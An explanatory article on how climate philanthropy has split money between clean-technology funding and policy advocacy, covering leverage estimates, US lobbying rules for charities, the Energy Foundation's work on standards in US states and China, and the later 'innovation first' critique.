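# How climate philanthropy divided funding between technology development and policy advocacy

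## What climate funders were choosing between

Climate philanthropy is private giving meant to limit climate change or help people live with it. Since the early 1990s, funders have disagreed about how to spend the part meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which they call mitigation. Some have paid to develop clean technology through laboratory research, start-up companies and first-of-a-kind plants. Others have paid people to push for changes to laws, regulations and public budgets. Some advisers favour combining the two by paying advocates to press governments for more energy research. All of these funders give tiny sums compared with what governments and companies spend on energy, and much of the argument depends on that difference.

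### Why markets supply too little clean technology

In the standard economic account, clean technology needs outside help because of two separate gaps in incentives, which Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) describe in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*. A factory pays for its labour and steel but not for the harm its smoke does to other people, so it has no financial reason to buy equipment that would cut the smoke. An inventor bears the whole cost of the work but collects only a fraction of the benefit, because rivals learn from the idea, competition pushes the price down and customers keep much of the value. Together, these gaps leave clean technology "doubly underprovided by markets".

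The usual remedy for unpaid damage is a carbon price, which governments can set in two ways. A carbon tax charges firms a fixed amount per tonne and leaves them to decide how much to cut. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions by law, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets firms trade them. At a permit price of $21, close to the worldwide average carbon price in the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), a firm that can cut a tonne for $10 will do so and sell its spare permit. A firm whose cuts cost $60 a tonne will buy that permit, so the cuts happen where they are cheap. The World Bank counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which together put a direct price on just over 29% of global emissions.

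The inventor's problem calls for a different remedy, usually public money for research and early plants. Policy analysts call support for invention and demonstration "technology push", and rules or subsidies that create buyers "demand pull". A carbon price is a form of demand pull. The two overlap, because manufacturers learn to cut their costs as they produce more, and their competitors pick up some of those lessons for free.

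Jaffe and colleagues regard a price or cap on emissions as the most important element of a cost-effective policy, and they warn that technology policy can be a costly substitute for it. They also accept technology policy as a second-best option, because environmental policy has practical limits. Much of the disagreement among climate funders is about how tight those limits are. The IPCC's *Innovation, technology development and transfer* concluded that combining research funding with policies that create demand lowers costs faster than either does alone. That is advice for governments, which can do both. A donor adds a little to what governments are already doing, and still has to guess which of the two is more underfunded.

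### Four uses of money

"Technology" and "policy" are too broad to describe the donors' choice well, because two funders can both pay for policy work and want quite different things from a government. Most climate philanthropy falls into four categories, based on what the money is used for.

Direct technology funding pays for research, companies or first plants. In October 2022 Breakthrough Energy, the climate organisation that Bill Gates founded, announced a $50 million grant to LanzaJet for a plant in Georgia that turns ethanol into jet fuel. The money came from a programme that pools corporate and philanthropic contributions for first commercial-scale projects. Fortune (2022) put the cost of the plant at $200 million, with the rest coming from LanzaJet's shareholders, including Shell and British Airways. Construction had been under way for two years, and inflation had raised the cost.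 Without the grant, the fuel would have cost 25% more than ordinary jet fuel. Breakthrough Energy expected the plant to run in 2023, but LanzaJet (2025) announced its first jet fuel there in November 2025.

Innovation advocacy tries to increase or improve public funding for developing clean technology. Founders Pledge, a charity that runs a climate fund, describes one such grant, of $450,000, in its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*. The recipient, Clean Tomorrow, mapped federal energy research programmes and made the case to Congress for $25 billion in research and development funding at the Department of Energy by 2030.

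Advocacy for rules and carbon prices aims to create demand for clean technology ("demand pull") or to make polluting harder and more expensive. The best-known American example is Beyond Coal, a campaign led by the Sierra Club, a large environmental membership group. The campaign presses utilities and state and local politicians to close particular coal units, often by suing. *Winning on Climate Change* (Platt, Burwell and colleagues, 2023), a review by the consultancy Bridgespan, reports that Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's foundation, had by then put more than $170 million into the campaign.

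The remaining use of funds is diplomacy or public mobilisation, which means paying for the groundwork of international agreements or for movements that demand action. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a British funder, spent about $15 million over eight or nine years on work towards the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. These coolants, used in refrigerators and air conditioners, are thousands of times more potent as greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide. According to Platt and colleagues, the foundation first spent several hundred thousand dollars on a study, which found that replacing the coolants could also improve energy efficiency. It then supported wider advocacy alongside other funders, and by June 2023, 150 nations had ratified the agreement.

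The four uses overlap. Beyond Coal both mobilizes the public and goes to court, and a campaign for research budgets may also ask for subsidies that create buyers. The distinction between funding a plant and the other three uses is fairly firm, though. Donors who fund a plant are paying for construction, even if the plant is never finished, while donors to the other three are trying to change the odds that someone else will make a particular decision.

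### Small sums and the appeal of leverage

Foundations gave $6 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, according to *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026), published by ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks the field. Menon and Dooley put worldwide clean energy investment at $2.2 trillion in 2025, or about $6 billion a day, so a year of foundation giving is about equal to one day of that investment. *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (International Energy Agency, 2026) gives figures that fall between these two totals.

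| Flow of money | Amount | Multiple of foundation giving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation giving for mitigation, 2024 | $6 billion | 1 | Menon and Dooley |
| Venture capital for energy start-ups, 2025 | $27 billion | 4.5 | IEA |
| Public energy research and development, 2025 | $55 billion | 9 | IEA |
| Corporate energy research and development, 2024 | $160 billion | 27 | IEA |
| Clean energy investment, 2025 | $2.2 trillion | 367 | Menon and Dooley |

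These rows measure slightly different things, though the differences don't change the orders of magnitude. The research and venture figures cover all energy, including fossil fuels. Clean energy investment is a broad category, and the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) gives a similar total for 2026, which includes grids, storage, nuclear power and efficiency. It also includes public money, since state-owned companies and public subsidies supply part of the world's energy investment, according to the breakdown in the IEA's *The financial choices shaping our energy futures* (2026).

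Now take a foundation with $10 million to spend. If it pays for research directly, it adds about 0.02% to the world's public energy research. Suppose instead that it tries to move the public budget. A rise of 1% is worth $550 million a year. Counted purely in research dollars, the campaign breaks even if it makes such a rise about two percentage points likelier and the rise lasts one year. If the rise lasts ten years, a fifth of a percentage point is enough. Funders call this leverage: the public or private money, or the emissions cut, that follows from each dollar given. In rough form,

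leverage = (change in probability × sum at stake) ÷ cost of the grant.

Johannes Ackva, who manages the Founders Pledge fund, puts climate philanthropy at about 1/200th of all climate spending and advises donors to back organisations that can influence how the public part of it is spent. The ratio depends on which donors are counted. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) includes individual donors and estimates the 2024 total at between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, or between 1/190th and 1/120th of clean energy investment.

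The formula is easy to abuse because nobody can observe its first term. The Clean Tomorrow grant would pay for itself if it raised the chance of an extra $1 billion for research by one in 2,200. That may be a low bar, but no evidence could show whether the grant cleared it. The formula also treats a public research dollar as equal to a donated one. Some evidence on public research is encouraging. The IEA reports that the most complete evaluations, of several long-running US programmes, found economic benefits at least three times the cost. However, those benefits were mostly equipment sales and cheaper energy, whereas climate donors care about emissions.

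Direct funders can claim leverage too. LanzaJet's shareholders put in three dollars for every dollar of the Breakthrough Energy grant. But they had started building two years before the grant, so it is unlikely to have attracted their money. According to Fortune, the grant mainly lowered the price of the fuel.

### What US law lets charities spend on lobbying

Tax law limits how far American donors can act on this arithmetic by restricting lobbying, but it defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence legislation. The Internal Revenue Service counts bills, resolutions and ballot measures as legislation, but not actions by executive, judicial or administrative bodies. As the Alliance for Justice's *Administrative Advocacy* explains, a charity may therefore spend as much as it likes on lawsuits or on persuading the Environmental Protection Agency to write a stricter rule, and much climate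 advocacy takes these forms.

Private foundations face the tightest rule. They owe an excise tax on any lobbying they pay for, whether they approach legislators directly or urge the public to do so. But they can still give grants to public charities that lobby. Under the federal regulation *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a foundation owes no tax on a general support grant, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying, unless the foundation earmarked the money for that purpose. A foundation can also fund a specific project tax-free, up to the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. In one worked example, a $200,000 project has $20,000 budgeted for lobbying. A grant of $150,000 is not taxed, and one of $180,000 would not be either, but a grant of $200,000 includes $20,000 of taxable spending.

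Foundations can also publish research that takes sides on a bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The IRS's *Taxable expenditures* describes an exception that also lets them sponsor discussion of broad problems, as long as the discussion doesn't address the merits of a specific bill.

The charities that receive these grants usually hold their tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They may lobby, but not as a "substantial part" of what they do. Because that phrase is vague, most of them can choose a numerical limit instead, which the IRS explains in *Measuring lobbying activity*. Under this limit, a charity may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share of each further slice, up to a ceiling of $1 million, which it reaches at a budget of $17 million. A charity that spends $100 million a year can therefore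 put only 1% of it into lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit in any year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that exceeds it heavily over four years can lose its exemption. Social welfare organisations, which are exempt under section 501(c)(4), may make lobbying their primary activity and can also do some election work.

Investments come under different rules, which are meant to stop foundations from gambling with charitable assets. The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* explains that a foundation owes a 10% tax on any investment risky enough to endanger its charitable purpose. Program-related investments are exempt. These can include shares in a for-profit company, as long as the main purpose is charitable and neither profit nor influence over legislation is a significant aim. If the company then lobbies on a bill that directly affects it, the regulation generally does not attribute that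 spending to the foundation, provided the foundation did not earmark the money for lobbying. These limits do not apply to a rich individual who invests personal money through an ordinary fund, because that person has no charitable exemption to protect.

### Why advocacy is hard to judge

To know what a grant achieved, a funder has to estimate what would have happened without it. A job-training charity can do this by comparing people who took its classes with similar people who did not. A campaign for a national bill has no such comparison group, because there is no second national legislature that went without the campaign.

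Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt described the difficulties of evaluating advocacy in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011. No law passes because of one organisation alone, though many will claim the credit. Opponents also learn, so a tactic that worked once may fail when it is tried again. Their main example compares the 2010 US health care law with the cap-and-trade bill that failed in the same Congress. Advocates for both had spent years and large sums on broadly similar strategies, and Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference in outcome may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck".

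Most advocacy fails, so a funder's own record is a poor guide to whether its grants were good bets. Ten grants that each have a one-in-twenty chance of success will all fail about 60% of the time, even if every one was worth making. Teles and Schmitt recommend judging whole portfolios over long periods, and judging the skill of organisations more than the results of projects. This is sensible, but even with twenty such grants, the chance of no success is more than a third.

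Coal plants are a partial exception, because there are hundreds of them and campaigners targeted only some. In *Kicking Ash*, Drake and York (2021) used data on American coal units from 2008 to 2016 to estimate how much various pressures shortened a unit's life. Being a Beyond Coal target brought retirement forward by 24.4 months on average, the largest per-unit effect they found. Federal regulation had a larger total effect because it applied to more units. They detected no effect from the level of natural gas prices, though many people credit cheap gas with coal's decline. Steadier gas prices did have a detectable effect.

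Funders usually describe the campaign's results by counting closures. Platt and colleagues list 372 coal plants that had closed or planned to close by 2023, while noting that cheap gas and renewables were partly responsible. That count is accurate, but it doesn't measure how much the campaign changed. The campaign is estimated to have brought retirements forward by about two years, for units that normally run for 50 to 60 years, as Drake and York explain in The Conversation's *What's really driving coal power's demise*. Two years of a coal unit's emissions is still a great deal of carbon dioxide.

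Even this estimate is uncertain. Campaigners do not choose targets at random, and if they chose units that were already in trouble for reasons the data missed, 24.4 months is too high. The estimate could also understate what advocacy as a whole achieved, because environmental groups press for federal regulation too, and the study counts whatever they contributed to the rules as an effect of regulation.

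## The Energy Foundation and clean energy standards in the US and China, 1991–2007

In 1991 the Rockefeller Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up the Energy Foundation in California to make energy grants on their behalf. As a regrantor, it took money from several foundations and passed it on under one strategy. Accounts of the starting sum differ. The Rockefeller Foundation records a joint commitment of $100 million over ten years, the MacArthur Foundation mentions $50 million of its own plus matching grants, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Energy Foundation* puts the three founders' combined pledge in 1991 at $20 million. The Hewlett and Packard foundations joined later.

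Pooling the money gave the funders a single specialist staff and fewer overlapping grants, and it saved grantees from pitching the same project to several foundations. Pooling also concentrated many decisions in one office. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, describes the Energy Foundation as an early case of strategic philanthropy, in which the funder sets the goal and the plan, then picks grantees to carry it out. The plan relied mostly on demand pull, meaning rules that would make utilities and manufacturers buy or build cleaner equipment.

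### How the state standards came about

States make much of American electricity policy. Their legislatures write the laws, and their public utility commissions, which regulate power companies, apply them when approving prices and investments. Few voters follow these decisions, so a small group with expertise and good local contacts can influence them. Trying to persuade a commission also does not count as lobbying under the tax code. In the 1990s, many states were already rewriting their rules to replace monopoly utilities with competition, which gave advocates of renewable energy an opening.

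The advocates did not yet know which policy to ask for. *How Can Foundations Change Public Policy?*, by the political scientist Leah Stokes (2017), describes how the Energy Foundation then funded a "utility advocates network" that combined regional groups, which could work on particular states, with national groups, which had technical knowledge to share. The groups met regularly to argue over policy. In California, some wanted a charge on electricity bills to pay for new energy technology, others thought it would be enough to let customers choose cleaner power, and a third camp favoured a new idea, the renewable portfolio standard.

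A renewable energy standard legally requires utilities to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources by a given date. Arizona's 2006 standard, for example, required 15% by 2025. A clean energy standard is broader and can also count nuclear power and other low-carbon sources. The legislature doesn't have to choose a technology or find money in the budget, because utilities pick the cheapest renewable power they can get and pass the cost on to customers.

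Once the network had a policy, its members divided the work. Technical groups designed the details and negotiated them with officials and utilities, while grassroots groups pressed politicians to pass the law. The foundation funded both kinds of group in the same state, often for many years, so that when a legislature took up electricity reform, the advocates already had a proposal and knew the decision-makers. Hal Harvey, one of the foundation's founders, told Stokes that "social change has decadal time scales". A few states had small renewable targets before the network adopted the idea, but the policy was not spreading. By 2019, 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed a standard.

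Nisbet reports that the foundation takes credit for renewable mandates in dozens of states. Stokes gives good reason to think its grants helped turn an obscure idea into a workable proposal, and she quotes a grantee, Alan Nogee of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who calls it the leading funder of renewable energy work at the time. But neither Nogee, who received the money, nor Harvey, who helped give it away, is an independent judge of the foundation's influence. Stokes doesn't compare states where the foundation spent heavily with states where it spent little, so we can't tell from her account how many standards would have passed without its grants, or how much later.

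### What the standards did to prices and emissions

The economists Michael Greenstone and Ishan Nath produced the best-known estimates in successive versions of *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?* They could compare changes in adopting states with changes elsewhere over the same period because states adopted their standards in different years and some never did.

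Greenstone and Nath found that electricity prices were 11% higher seven years after a standard passed. In the 2019 version of their paper, they put the rise at 17% after twelve years. The required share of renewable power had grown by only 1.8 percentage points after seven years and 4.2 points after twelve. Greenstone and Nath (2021) estimated that carbon emissions fell by 10–25% after seven years, at a cost of $60 to $300 per tonne. In the version on Greenstone's website, they give ranges of 8–17% and $86 to $211, and warn that the emissions estimates, unlike the price estimates, vary with the statistical model. Even $86 is about four times the worldwide average carbon price of $21.

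An extra 1.8% of supply from renewables would not by itself explain an 8% fall in emissions. Coal power emits somewhat less than twice as much carbon per unit as the average for American electricity in the 2000s, so emissions would fall by only about 3% even if the renewables displaced nothing but coal. Either the standards changed power systems in ways that the required share doesn't capture, or something else was also cutting emissions in the adopting states.

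The second possibility is close to the complaint in Axios' *Renewable portfolio standards have delivered cheaper renewable energy* (2019) that Greenstone and Nath average together 29 quite different laws and cannot separate their effects from those of other policies. Many states passed their standard as part of a sweeping reform of the electricity sector, which could have changed prices on its own. These reforms helped advocates get the standards passed, but they also make the standards' effects hard to measure. Other economists have found price rises as small as 2%, and some find little effect on how much renewable power states install.

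The cost per tonne also leaves out any fall in wind and solar equipment prices caused by the demand the standards created. Greenstone and Nath acknowledge this and find suggestive evidence that each added unit of required clean power became cheaper after 2010. If American demand made solar panels cheaper worldwide, counting emissions only in the adopting states misses much of the benefit.

### Standards and industrial targets in China

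The Energy Foundation also ran a China Sustainable Energy Program, to which Packard and Hewlett were giving $7 million a year by 2004. American-style campaigning was not possible in China, so the program funded the Chinese institutes that did the technical work behind regulations and the foreign specialists who advised those institutes.

The appliance work shows the method most clearly. In February 2002 the government's standards institute began a foundation-funded study of how much energy China could save by 2020 with new standards and labels for its main energy-using products. The study was meant to help the government decide which standards to set first (China National Institute of Standardization, 2003). The institute then drafted efficiency rules for air conditioners with Tianjin University and others, also with the foundation's support, and the government issued them in September 2004.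 From March 2005 the rules banned the least efficient 30% of models on the market. By 2009 every manufacturer had to match what the best 20% were already achieving. The Energy Foundation's programme newsletter, *China Clippings* (2004), predicted that the rules would avoid the need for 72 large coal plants by 2020.

Grants could plausibly have led to regulation this way, but the foundation was not the only contributor. For a clothes-washer standard, Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, lists its own staff, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the appliance-standards group CLASP alongside the foundation. CLASP later noted that nobody had evaluated the impact of China's 1999–2005 standards and labels on a consistent basis.

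The Chinese government had strong reasons of its own to regulate cars. In September 2004 it issued its first fuel economy standards, which set a minimum for every new model in each weight class and were toughest on the heaviest vehicles. Zhang Jianwei, a senior official at the agency that wrote them, had told the New York Times that energy security was the main concern and that global warming had received little attention. The Energy Foundation (2004) reprinted the article in its newsletter and reported that more than 150 newspaper editorials in China had supported the standards on grounds of oil security. Oliver, Gallagher and colleagues (2009) add in *China's Fuel Economy Standards for Passenger Vehicles* that the government also wanted foreign carmakers to bring better technology to China and domestic carmakers to catch up.

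A government that wants to save oil still needs someone to work out the weight classes, test methods and limits. When the standards passed, the foundation congratulated a Chinese automotive research centre and several experts, including its own programme officer, He Dongquan, and the consultant Feng An. Their work may have brought the rules in earlier or made them stricter, which would matter a lot even if China was going to regulate cars anyway. Oliver and colleagues found that the fuel consumption of new cars fell by 11.5%. In *Structure and impacts of fuel economy standards for passenger cars in China*, Wagner, An and Wang (2009) put the fall at about 11% between 2002 and 2006, although An had advised the government on the rules he was assessing. Neither figure shows how much consumption would have fallen without the standards.

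The programme promoted research as well as demand-pull policies. According to the foundation, its grantees developed the Chinese science ministry's $100 million research programme for hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles, an early example of innovation advocacy.

The largest claim concerns heavy industry. In 2003 two steel companies in Shandong province agreed with the provincial government to cut their energy use. The agreement followed European schemes in which firms negotiate targets and get technical help to meet them. The foundation's China programme was a sponsor of Berkeley Lab's report on the scheme, *Development of an energy conservation voluntary agreement pilot project*. By 2005 both companies had cut their energy use per tonne of steel by at least 9%. Price, Wang and Yun (2010), in *The Challenge of Reducing Energy Consumption of the Top-1000 Largest Industrial Enterprises*, write that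 the pilot became a model for the Top-1000 programme, which the national government launched in April 2006. The programme covered about a thousand firms that together used a third of China's energy, and aimed to save the equivalent of 100 million tonnes of coal by 2010.

Price and colleagues expected the Top-1000 programme to deliver 10–25% of the savings China needed to meet its national efficiency goal. The Energy Foundation had helped to pay for the first version of their assessment, *China's Top-1000 Energy-Consuming Enterprises Program* (Price, Wang and Yun, 2008). *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a much later independent study, compared the Top-1000 firms with other large energy users that the government did not regulate until after 2011. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. Afterwards, the Top-1000 firms cut their energy use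 by 13–16% by producing less, and Chen and colleagues found no improvement in their energy efficiency relative to the comparison firms. Their parent groups moved about 40% of the lost output to sister companies outside the programme, and unrelated competitors also expanded. After accounting for these shifts, Chen and colleagues estimate a net saving of 48 million tonnes of coal equivalent a year.

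The foundation had sponsored work on voluntary agreements that included technical help for firms to become more efficient. Chen and colleagues found that in practice officials enforced quotas on total energy use, because efficiency was hard to monitor, and that technical help played a fairly minor role. Local leaders had good reason to be strict, because their promotion depended on meeting the targets. So the grants helped supply the model, but energy use fell mostly because of the quotas that the Chinese state added and enforced. Xiao, Yin and Moon (2023) matched participating firms with similar ones outside the programme and found that it reduced profitability by a third.

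### Five hundred tonnes for a dollar

By 2007 the foundation had quantified this record. *Design to Win* (2007), a report by the consultancy California Environmental Associates on how philanthropy should fight climate change, lists the figures on its last page, in a table of past successes "based on input from Energy Foundation". The foundation co-sponsored the report. Its co-founder Eric Heitz sat on the funders' steering committee, as did Harvey, who had by then moved to Hewlett. The first four columns below come from that table, and the last two show the results if the grants deserve only part of the credit.

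| Target of the grants | Grants ($ million) | Cut in 2030 (million tonnes) | Tonnes per dollar, as published | With 10% of the credit | With 1% of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Top-1000 industrial programme | 1.2 | 590 | 507 | 51 | 5.1 |
| China: vehicle efficiency standards | 2.5 | 240 | 97 | 9.7 | 0.97 |
| China: appliance standards | 3.5 | 130 | 38 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| US: national appliance standards | 12 | 330 | 28 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
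| US: renewable portfolio standards | 23 | 550 | 24 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| US: federal vehicle fuel economy | 25 | 500 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| US: fighting conventional coal plants | 16 | 270 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.17 |

The published ratio is the emissions cut expected in 2030 alone, divided by the total funders had spent on the cause. For renewable standards, 550 million tonnes divided by $23 million is 24 tonnes per dollar, or about four cents a tonne. Small differences, such as a published 507 where the rounded figures give 492, presumably come from rounding.

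Comparing one year's carbon savings with all the spending understates the grants' effectiveness, since a standard that saves carbon in 2030 will also save some in the years before and after. If the savings from renewable standards grew steadily from nothing in 2007 to 550 million tonnes in 2030, they would total about 6.3 billion tonnes over that period, or 275 tonnes per dollar.

Full credit greatly inflates the ratios, because it assumes that no governor, official or company would have acted without the grants. That assumption is plainly wrong for the Chinese car standards. But the ratios remain favourable after a large discount. At 1% of the credit, renewable standards come out at 0.24 tonnes per dollar, or about $4 a tonne, which is still well below the average carbon price. This is the best argument for the foundation's approach, because even a donor who is very sceptical about the grants'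 influence could consider them worthwhile.

The emissions figures should also be lower. Price and colleagues use a factor of 2.42 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal equivalent, so the official Top-1000 target comes to 242 million tonnes, less than half of the 590 million in the table. Chen and colleagues' estimate of the net saving comes to about 116 million tonnes a year, which means the programme saved 97 tonnes per dollar with full credit and about one tonne per dollar with 1% credit. If the saving held for all five years of the programme, the total would be around 580 million tonnes, very close to the published 590 million, which is meant to be for one year.

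The table may have assumed that China would extend the programme, which it did in 2012, to about 16,000 firms. The table's figure of 550 million tonnes for renewable standards is harder to justify. American power plants emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes in 2007, so a cut of 8–17% across the whole country would be 190 to 410 million tonnes, and fewer than two-thirds of the states had a standard even in 2019. The requirements keep rising after the seventh year, but the table also counted a possible federal standard, which Congress had not passed. The 550 million tonnes is therefore a forecast, although the table is meant to list past successes. *Design to Win* also treats a forecast as a past result when it says that about $6 million in China has "already prevented nearly 1 gigaton of emissions". The three Chinese rows add up to 960 million tonnes, but that figure is for 2030.

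The choice of rows also makes the record look better. The three Chinese successes cost a total of $7.2 million over several years, roughly what the China programme received in a single year. A fair estimate of the programme's return would count its successes against its whole budget, including grants that achieved nothing. At $7 million a year for five years, the same 960 million tonnes would give 27 tonnes per dollar, before any discount for the programme's share of the credit. That is close to the American figures and far below 507. The next donor may not get as high a return, since China could adopt its first big industrial energy programme only once.

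These ratios exclude what other people pay. Electricity customers bear the cost of a renewable standard, which Greenstone and Nath put at $86 or more per tonne. Chen and colleagues calculate that the Top-1000 programme's benefits exceed its costs only if avoiding a tonne of carbon emissions is worth more than $161. A foundation can get a tonne of reductions for a few cents because others pay nearly all of the cost. A donor should therefore first ask whether the policy itself is worth having.

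### Did the foundation tame the movement?

The journalist Mark Dowie had a different objection, that the foundation's money had made environmentalists too polite. In Nisbet's summary, funders with their own outlooks and networks had handed their decisions to one staff, which favoured business-friendly reforms. During the electricity restructuring of the 1990s, the foundation allegedly sidelined consumer and activist groups concerned with fairness, went along with industry's wish for deregulation, and warned grantees who questioned the plan that they could lose their funding. By the mid-2000s, critics were predicting that a movement built this way could not beat the fossil fuel industry in Congress.

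Stokes describes the same foundation in the same decade very differently. In her account, grassroots groups had funding from the start and took part in the network's debates as equals, and Heitz says, "We don't pretend we can tell grantees what to do." A funder would be expected to say that, and grantees who felt pressure had an obvious reason not to complain in public.

Part of the wider charge can be tested with data. Dowie had also written that a handful of national groups, such as the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund, spent about 70% of all the money for nonprofit environmental advocacy and protection. He argued that most of them avoided challenging the power structures that do the most environmental harm, and that mainstream foundations making large environmental grants unsurprisingly favoured them for this reason. In *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, a 2005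 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, the public administration scholars Delfin and Tang sorted 1,118 environmental grants that 20 California foundations made in 2000. The big national groups received 11% of the grants. Their average grant was $367,000, against about $222,000 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. These figures imply that the big groups received about 17% of the dollars.

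So California's foundations did not give most of their environmental money to the national groups. But the data are weaker evidence against Dowie on climate. In the category that covers air pollution and climate change, grants averaged $143,000 for the national groups and $68,000 for other groups, and this time the difference was significant. The national groups also received significantly larger grants for policy work. Delfin and Tang attribute the pattern to expertise, since technical subjects and federal lobbying suit large professional organisations. That may well be right, but a critic could accept all these figures and still argue that this is how a movement comes to be run by its experts. The grant data also cannot show whether programme officers ever threatened to withhold future grants.

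The foundation's American and Chinese work now continues under two names. United States Energy Foundation supports a network of state coalitions that share an "unbranded campaign infrastructure", according to the MacArthur Foundation's *United States Energy Foundation*. MacArthur gave the organization another $2 million in 2025. Energy Foundation China funds policy research and work on standards, and MacArthur describes it as the main regrantor for foreign climate funders in China. Both organizations still concentrate much of other people's money and judgement in one place, as the foundation was intended to do in 1991, and Dowie disliked that concentration.

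## The argument for putting innovation first, 2004–2015

By 2004 the Energy Foundation's grantees had helped win new rules in American states and in China, but Congress had still not limited greenhouse gas emissions. That October, Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus released an essay that blamed the environmental movement and its funders for this failure. Both men were insiders. In a review of their later book, Kysar (2008) quotes their description of themselves as consultants to "environmental and progressive foundations and organizations".

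Shellenberger and Nordhaus, in *The Death of Environmentalism* (2004), drew on interviews with more than 25 leaders, thinkers and funders, including the Energy Foundation's co-founders, Hal Harvey and Eric Heitz. They wrote that foundations and green groups had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on global warming over 15 years and had "strikingly little to show for it". They thought campaigners kept repeating a routine that had worked in the 1970s: define a problem as environmental, design a technical remedy such as a pollution cap, then try to sell it to legislators. On car fuel economy, for instance, they argued that nobody had thought of offering carmakers help with their retirees' health costs in exchange for higher mileage standards, because campaigners did not consider health care an environmental issue.

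The charge applies more to Congress than to other governments. Shellenberger and Nordhaus themselves praised China's new fuel economy standards, and the Energy Foundation had funded work on those standards.

Their alternative was the New Apollo Project, a ten-year programme of public investment meant to free the United States from oil and create millions of jobs. Heitz told them he thought it was "the best angle". At this stage the investment was mainly a way to build a coalition with unions and businesses. Carl Pope, who ran the Sierra Club, co-chaired the alliance promoting New Apollo, but he still felt he had to answer the essay. He addressed his reply, *There Is Something Different About Global Warming* (Pope, 2004), to environmental grantmakers, whose money was at stake.

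### From coalition-building to the price of energy

Shellenberger and Nordhaus had also founded the Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank unconnected to Bill Gates's later Breakthrough Energy. By 2008 they were making an argument about prices, most fully in *Fast, Clean, & Cheap* (Shellenberger, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2008). After the Copenhagen climate summit failed to produce a binding treaty, fourteen academics, analysts and advocates developed the argument in *The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010). Eighteen authors then named the outlook ecomodernism in the Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015). Ecomodernists think that better technology and more intensive farming and energy production can let people prosper while taking less from nature.

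With some differences of emphasis, the argument goes like this:

1. Voters will not accept much higher energy prices.
2. Poor countries will use far more energy as they grow, and will not give up growth to cut emissions.
3. Existing clean technology costs too much, or cannot expand far enough, to replace fossil fuels.
4. Governments should therefore spend public money on making clean energy cheap before they try to make fossil fuels expensive.

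The first and third steps together create what Shellenberger and colleagues call a Gordian knot. Legislation then before Congress would have priced carbon dioxide at about $7–12 a ton. At that price, companies would save some energy and switch from coal to gas, but they would not build solar plants or capture carbon. A price high enough to make those worthwhile would provoke a revolt over energy bills. They argue that the only solution is to lower the cost of clean technology.

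The "innovation first" proposals left room for carbon pricing and funded deployment as well as research. Shellenberger and colleagues wanted $300 billion of public money over ten years, with auctioned pollution permits as one possible source. The money would pay for research, a better grid, and purchases of solar panels and batteries until their prices fell. Their model was the microchip, whose price fell from $1,000 to between $20 and $30 in the roughly five years that the federal government guaranteed a market for it. Prins and colleagues proposed a low, slowly rising carbon tax reserved for energy innovation. In the terms used earlier, both plans combined technology push with demand pull funded by taxpayers.

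### What voters will pay for

Roger Pielke, a political scientist and one of the Hartwell authors, gave the claim about voters its best-known form. His "iron law" of climate policy, from his 2010 book *The Climate Fix*, holds that when policies for economic growth conflict with policies for cutting emissions, growth wins every time. In *The Iron Law of Climate Policy*, Pielke illustrates this with the physicist Steven Chu, who argued in 2008 that American petrol needed to cost $9 or $10 a gallon. In 2012, as energy secretary, Chu told the Senate that he no longer thought so.

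Polls support the iron law, at least for charges that people can see. Pielke (2026) reports in *Understanding the 'Iron Law' of Climate Policy* on a survey of more than 3,000 registered voters just before the 2024 election. To fight climate change, 47% supported paying an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill, and 26% supported paying $20. Canada's government scrapped its carbon charge on consumers' fuel in 2025 and kept the one on large industrial emitters.

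Policies with less visible costs have fared better. Most of the states that passed renewable standards kept them, despite the 11% rise in electricity prices that Greenstone and Nath found. That rise would add $11 to a $100 monthly bill, about the amount at which support and opposition were equal in another poll that Pielke cites. Shellenberger and colleagues cited Europe's carbon price as a warning because it had fallen to €0.10 in 2007, but it passed €100 in 2023. Pielke accepts carbon prices that stay "sufficiently modest", but he gives no figure, so any price that survives can count as modest. His law is a good warning against taxing petrol to change behaviour, but a funder can't use it to work out how high an industrial carbon price could go.

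The argument also depends on public investment being easier to pass than a carbon price. Polls supported Shellenberger and colleagues on this point too, including one in which 65% of Americans favoured a research effort costing up to $30 billion a year. In 2010 the Breakthrough Institute's *Post-Partisan Power*, written with scholars from the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution, called for raising federal spending on energy innovation from about $4 billion to $25 billion a year. Grist's *Are the politics of public investment really easier* (2010) answered that one conservative scholar's signature proved little, because Republicans in Congress had been trying to cut clean energy funding for 30 years.

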